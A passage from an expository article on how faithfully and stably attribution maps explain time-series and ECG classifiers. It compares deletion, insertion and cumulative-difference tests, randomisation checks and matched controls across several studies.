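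The paper also tested other masking values on data from an electricity transformer. It deleted the highest-scored readings and measured how much the prediction error grew. Masking with zeros instead of channel means reduced this growth by 4.0 per cent, and masking with noise reduced it by 4.8 per cent. These small differences show that the maps were about equally good at finding readings whose deletion harms the prediction, but the maps may still have differed, since deleting different readings can raise the error by the same amount. None of these tests compared the map of a clean recording with that of a corrupted one.

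### What smoothness costs

Many of the steadier methods produce smoother or coarser maps, as long occlusion windows do, and these maps can look stable just because they are smooth or coarse. In the TimeREISE study, the average difference between neighbouring scores was 0.027 for TimeREISE and 0.057 for occlusion. Mercier and colleagues attribute TimeREISE's smoother maps to its interpolated masks.

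If a map's errors are independent at each sample, averaging over 16 neighbouring samples reduces the typical error to a quarter. An event that fills all 16 samples keeps its height in the middle, so it stands out four times as clearly. But an event one sample long shrinks to a sixteenth of its height. If it was originally four times as high as the typical error, it is now only as high as the error. A sensitivity test would show a steadier map in both cases, even though the one-sample event no longer stands out.

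Fine detail can also become ambiguous. On series with a single abnormal reading, both occlusion and TimeREISE highlighted the surrounding readings as well. Mercier and colleagues defend this by arguing that changing the neighbours influences the peak, which is reasonable because a peak is defined relative to its surroundings. But a method that spreads its scores would highlight the neighbours even if the network ignored them, so the map cannot show whether the network uses them. Hiding the neighbours while leaving the peak intact could show this.

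GroupSegment-SHAP loses more detail. It reduces a 12-lead ECG with 12,000 readings to about 32 pieces, each at least a second long. This is enough to show a cardiologist which second to look at, but the spike of a broad beat is much shorter, so its score spreads over the whole piece.

Tran and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the number of segments that InteDisUX starts with. More segments improved the faithfulness score but usually made the maps less robust. Comparisons between methods should therefore bring all maps to the same resolution, for example by averaging each one over the same one-second blocks. If TimeREISE or a Shapley method is still steadier than occlusion at that resolution, the improvement comes from the masks rather than from coarser maps.

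## Whether a stable map is also a correct one

A map that always highlights the middle second of the recording would pass any stability test, but it contains no information about the model. If every window in the dataset has a heartbeat in the middle, the map will also look medically plausible.

A map can also change and still be correct. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, so the P wave, a small bump before each QRS complex, disappears and the beats come at irregular intervals. A classifier could use either sign. Muscle noise hides the region around a P wave long before it hides the tall QRS spikes, so a classifier that relied on the P-wave region in a clean recording may rely on the timing of the spikes instead in a noisy one. A faithful map would then have to change. Of the three causes of a changed map, this is different evidence, but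 it would still lower a stability score.

The usual tests of whether a map is faithful are deletion and insertion.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test, which the image literature also calls pixel flipping, has four steps:

1. Sort the segments from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the highest-scored segment with a replacement value, run the model and record its output.
3. Overwrite the next segment as well, and continue until none is left.
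4. Average the recorded outputs to get the area under the deletion curve.

In the deletion test, a good map gives a low average output because the output falls early. Insertion starts from a recording made only of replacement values and restores the segments in the same order, so a good map gives a high average. The two tests are closely related because, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes, restoring the most important segments gives the same input as deleting all the others.

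The four-segment ECG, again with invented outputs, illustrates both tests. Its occlusion map ranks the segments 2, 3, 1, 4. A poor map might rank them 3, 1, 4, 2, with the broad beat (segment 2) last.

| Segments deleted or restored | Deletion, occlusion map | Deletion, poor map | Insertion, occlusion map | Insertion, poor map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
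| 3 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Real maps often do well on one of the deletion and insertion tests and badly on the other. On photographs, *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) found that deletion rewards maps that pick out individual pixels, while insertion rewards connected regions. Occlusion did very well on insertion, as expected of a method that works in windows. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because insertion starts from a blank input unlike any real one, and its score depends on an arbitrary choice of blank.

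A fall in the output also has to be compared with a baseline. *EvalAttAI* (2023) replaces the map with random noise and tests whether the real map makes accuracy fall faster. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), accuracy falls partly because the deleted pixels carried information and partly because an image full of isolated holes is unlike the images the network was trained on. A random order makes a different pattern of holes from a map that highlights one block, so the difference in accuracy between them may partly reflect the pattern of holes rather than the information deleted.

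### Why occlusion has a head start

The first step of the deletion test is an occlusion measurement. In the example, overwriting segment 2 lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.40, so the segment's occlusion score is 0.50. If the test uses the same segments and replacement value as the occlusion map, no other map can cause a larger drop at this step. If the segments also contribute independently, as in a linear model, the occlusion order is the best possible at every later step too. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) similarly notes that the order a brute-force search would choose to optimise such a test is related to occlusion.

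A good deletion score is weak evidence that an occlusion map is correct. It is still some evidence, because the later steps of the deletion test hide several segments at once, while the map measures only the effect of hiding one. If two beats are redundant, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. The test may then delete them last, and the map may fail.

Changing the replacement value removes part of the advantage and can change which method ranks first. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared seven attribution methods under 16 ways of overwriting the signal. They overwrote more and more of each recording, starting with the highest-scored parts, and rated a method higher when the predicted class changed for more recordings.

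| Dataset and replacement | Recordings | Occlusion | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 3,601 | 2,029 | 1,746 |
| FordA, inverted reading | 3,601 | 1,639 | 1,744 |
| FordA, segments set to an extreme high value | 3,601 | 1,445 | 1,997 |
| FordB, zero | 3,636 | 1,614 | 1,777 |
| ElectricDevices, zero | 8,926 | 5,249 | 8,782 |

On FordA, occlusion ranked first with zeros and last with extreme values. On the other two datasets it trailed even with zeros, so the advantage it gets from zeros does not guarantee a high rank.

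But some of these counts look odd. On FordA, when single readings were overwritten, the other six methods scored between 1,743 and 1,746 with every replacement, although they work in different ways. That is about half of the recordings, and the dataset has two classes, so the network probably assigned nearly every heavily damaged recording to the same class, whichever readings were overwritten. Schlegel and Keim overwrote up to three quarters of each recording, and at that point the test measures how the network classifies badly damaged data. Their advice to use several replacements is sound, but overwriting much less of each recording would also help. Reporting results separately for each class would help too, since Baer and colleagues showed that the effect of a replacement can depend strongly on the class.

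Another remedy is to evaluate a map using models other than the one it explains. In *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) trained several independent classifiers, overwrote the highlighted samples in several ways, averaged the classifiers' loss of accuracy and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. A random map serves as the lower reference, and a perfect map serves as the upper one where the truly relevant samples are known. In their opening illustration, the best real method scores 0.90, while a gradient method applied to a ResNet scores 0.06, barely above random.

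Scoring with the committee doesn't favour occlusion of one particular network, but it measures whether the highlighted samples help to classify the data, and the explained network may be using something else. Suppose a classifier recognises patients by the mains hum of one hospital ward. A faithful map would highlight the hum, but removing the hum would barely affect the committee, so the map would score poorly despite being correct. The 0.06 could likewise mean either that the gradient method failed or that this ResNet relied on samples the other classifiers don't use. Nguyen and colleagues say that they measure relevance to the task, which is useful for finding the informative part of a movement but can't replace a test on the network that made the prediction.

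### When the effects cancel out

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies another weakness of deletion tests for time series. Many tests delete the top readings all at once and compare the output before and after. If some of those readings push the prediction up and others push it down, their effects cancel.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.50 for a patient. One reading raises the risk by 0.20, another lowers it by 0.20, and two minor ones raise it by 0.05 each. A correct map ranks the two strong readings first, but deleting both leaves the risk at 0.50, so the deletion test finds no effect. A worse map that ranks the minor readings first scores higher because deleting them lowers the risk by 0.10.

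Jang and colleagues instead delete one reading at a time and add up the changes along the way. Their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σ ‖*F*(*X*ₖ) − *F*(*X*ₖ₊₁)‖₁

where *X*ₖ is the recording after deleting the *k* readings with the highest absolute scores, *F* is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences over the classes. With two classes, every change counts twice, so the correct map scores 0.80 and the worse one 0.20. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-scored readings first and should stay small.

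The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Jang and colleagues ordered integrated-gradients scores by signed value and by absolute value on a network that predicts deaths in hospital. Deleting the top 10 per cent of readings left 85.5 per cent of predictions unchanged with the signed order and 97.4 per cent with the absolute order, so the signed order does better on the usual test. The absolute order does better on CPD, scoring 0.342 against 0.248. In a larger comparison, a learned-mask method called ContraLSP changed the most predictions but had the lowest CPD.

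Occluding single readings did badly on the hospital records, with a CPD of 0.016 against 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.366 for TIMING, the paper's new method. On a synthetic dataset the three were close, at 0.191, 0.196 and 0.208. One possible reason for the difference is that hospital records have many missing entries. These entries can look important if occlusion fills them with random numbers, but a test that later overwrites them with zeros may not change the model's prediction.

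CPD has a flaw too, as the paper acknowledges. Deleting positive and negative readings alternately can inflate it, because the probability changes less as it nears 0 or 1. Suppose the probability starts at 0.5 and four readings each shift the log-odds by 2, two upwards and two downwards. Deleting both upward readings first lowers the probability to 0.12 and then 0.02, and the changes over all four deletions add up to 0.96. Alternating the deletions keeps returning the probability to 0.5, where it responds most, and the changes add up to 1.52, even though the same four readings are ranked at the top. An erratic network would also get a high CPD from jumps in its output that have little to do with the map.

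### Ninety networks and clean heartbeats

In March 2026, Arends and colleagues published several such checks on their 90 ECG networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses. They used 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients at one Dutch hospital and computed more than 1.5 million maps. Most of their 12 attribution methods use gradients, one estimates Shapley values by sampling, and none is sliding-window occlusion.

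The input was unusually clean. Each network received a median beat instead of the full ten seconds. The recording software computes this single representative heartbeat by aligning the beats and reducing the noise. The input had no added noise, gaps or dead channels that could explain any disagreement.

So even without any corruption, the mean correlation between retrained networks was 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. Guided GradCAM had the lowest correlation, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82. The correlation over all methods averaged 0.57 even for normal sinus rhythm, where one might expect the networks to rely on the same few features. Different methods applied to the same network usually agreed even less, although two closely related methods, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, had a correlation of 0.96.

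Some of this disagreement may not count against the methods. Arends and colleagues suggest that training from different starting points leads to different but equally valid internal representations. If so, some of the maps should differ, because the networks use different evidence. Swapping the maps between networks would help to test this. If overwriting the samples highlighted for network A reduces A's accuracy more than overwriting those highlighted for network B, and the reverse is true for B, then the maps reflect real differences between the networks.

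The weight-randomisation check tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The always-the-middle map would fail, because it would stay the same whatever the weights. Arends and colleagues ran the check on only one network, which detects atrial fibrillation. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. All the correlations fell sharply within three steps, as did the network's accuracy. Most ended near zero, but those for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not, so these methods' maps still partly resembled the originals after the trained weights were gone.

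A correct method can also produce a correlation above zero. In the linear model, occlusion scores depend on the readings as well as the weights. Even with random weights, a spike ten times as far from the replacement value as its surroundings gets an absolute score ten times as large on average. Occlusion maps from the trained and the random network could therefore both highlight the QRS complex and both be accurate. The check is best at detecting maps that hardly change when the weights are randomized.

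In the last experiment, Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scored 1 per cent of the samples, then the next, up to 30 per cent, with values interpolated from neighbouring samples plus some random noise. With SmoothGrad's maps, the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. It fell to 0.65 for three other methods and to about 0.75 for most of the rest, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM. The main paper gives no result for replacing samples in a random order, so it is hard to say whether GradCAM's ranking was better than a random one.

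SmoothGrad produced the most consistent maps, and deleting the points it highlighted hurt the network's performance most, but it failed the randomisation check. Its deletion result may be partly due to the test's design. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input should find the places where the network is sensitive to noise, and the deletion test puts noise in those places.

### A matched control

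*A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, the 2026 study of atrial fibrillation, tested a classifier in a way that is easier to interpret. It includes occlusion maps of two recordings but treats them as descriptive. For evidence, the researchers chose three parts of the heartbeat in advance and hid each one in every beat and all 12 leads of 20,000 recordings, 1,308 of them with atrial fibrillation. As a control, they hid stretches of the same total length at random positions. Sensitivity is the share of atrial-fibrillation recordings that the network detected.

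| Hidden part | ROC-AUC | Drop in ROC-AUC | Drop in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – | – |
| P-wave interval | 0.707 | 0.268 | 0.674 |
| QRS complex | 0.726 | 0.250 | 0.808 |
| T wave | 0.956 | 0.019 | 0.265 |
| Random stretches | 0.962 | 0.014 | 0.110 |

The last row is needed to interpret the drop of 0.268, because part of that drop might come from the network's reaction to flat stretches, wherever they occur. Hiding random stretches lowered the score by only 0.014, including the effect of any information they removed, so flat stretches by themselves explain little of the drop. The drop of 0.019 for the T wave, the slower wave after the spike, is barely larger than the drop for random stretches, so it is weak evidence that the T wave contributes to the diagnosis.

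The random stretches match only in length. They do not repeat once per beat, as the occluded waves do, and a network might react to regularly spaced gaps. The T-wave result makes this unlikely, because those gaps also follow the heartbeat and barely lower ROC-AUC. The control is weaker for the QRS complex, because flattening the tallest spikes changes the signal far more than flattening a quiet stretch of equal length. A fairer control would also match the size of the change.

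Flattening the P-wave interval reduced sensitivity from 0.871 to 0.196, so the network probably relies on the fine, irregular activity that replaces the P wave in atrial fibrillation. If it relied on the missing P wave alone, flattening should have left its diagnosis in place, since a flat line has no P wave either. A map that highlighted the interval would not have shown which of these the network used.

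The study also deletes samples in the order given by integrated gradients. Deleting the top 10 per cent lowered ROC-AUC by 0.072, compared with 0.010 for a random order, and deleting half lowered it by 0.314, compared with 0.032. The attribution and the deletion both used zero as the reference value. This consistency was deliberate, but it gives integrated gradients the kind of advantage that occlusion has elsewhere. Deleting single samples at random is also a weak baseline, because at 500 samples per second the neighbouring samples contain nearly the same information. Deleting random blocks would have been a harder test.

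### When accuracy survives and the map does not

The same network's ROC-AUC was 0.978 with all 12 leads, 0.977 with six chosen at random, and 0.968 with lead II alone. The authors did not compare maps with and without the missing leads, so these results don't show whether the network's explanations are similarly stable.

Their figures suggest that a map of the leads would change completely. With all 12 leads present, hiding lead II lowers ROC-AUC by only 0.0016. When lead II is the only one left, hiding it leaves a blank input, so every patient gets the same output and ROC-AUC drops to 0.5, a loss of 0.468. Lead II becomes almost 300 times as important, even though the network performs almost as well with it alone as with all 12 leads. The same happens to the remaining beat when one of two redundant beats is lost.

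### What instability rules out

Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are unsuitable for critical uses such as healthcare and should serve at most as exploratory tools. They have a strong case against how people usually read the maps. A doctor who sees a highlighted T wave wants to know why the network made its diagnosis, and the highlight could refer to the wave's height, its shape or its distance from the spike. If retraining the same network moves the highlight, the map is also a poor basis for discovering new signs of disease. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated such maps only slightly above the midpoint, at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3.

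The case against occlusion as a measurement is much weaker. "Writing zeros into these 100 samples lowered this network's output by 0.50" is a fact about one network and one recording. Noise can change the number the next time without making the first measurement wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that perturbation methods directly estimate the effect of a feature, but that the result depends strongly on how many features are removed together. A map is therefore incomplete without its window length and replacement value.

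Both positions seem right about different claims. Errors arise when someone infers "the network made its diagnosis because of this beat" from "the output fell when this stretch was flattened". In the atrial-fibrillation study, that inference is better supported because the study used regions chosen in advance, a control and thousands of recordings. This makes its method a reasonable way to audit a classifier before a hospital uses it. The method is much less useful to the person with the loose electrode, because an average over 20,000 recordings cannot confirm the highlight on one of them. Confirming that highlight would require a matched control on that one recording.

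Even the audit applies to only one trained network. In that network, hiding the P-wave interval had a slightly larger effect than hiding the QRS complex (0.268 versus 0.250). When the authors trained the same design again under nearly the same conditions, its ROC-AUC on one set of recordings differed by 0.022, which is more than the 0.018 gap between the two effects. A retrained network might well rely more on the QRS complex, so a hospital that updates its classifier would need to repeat the audit.
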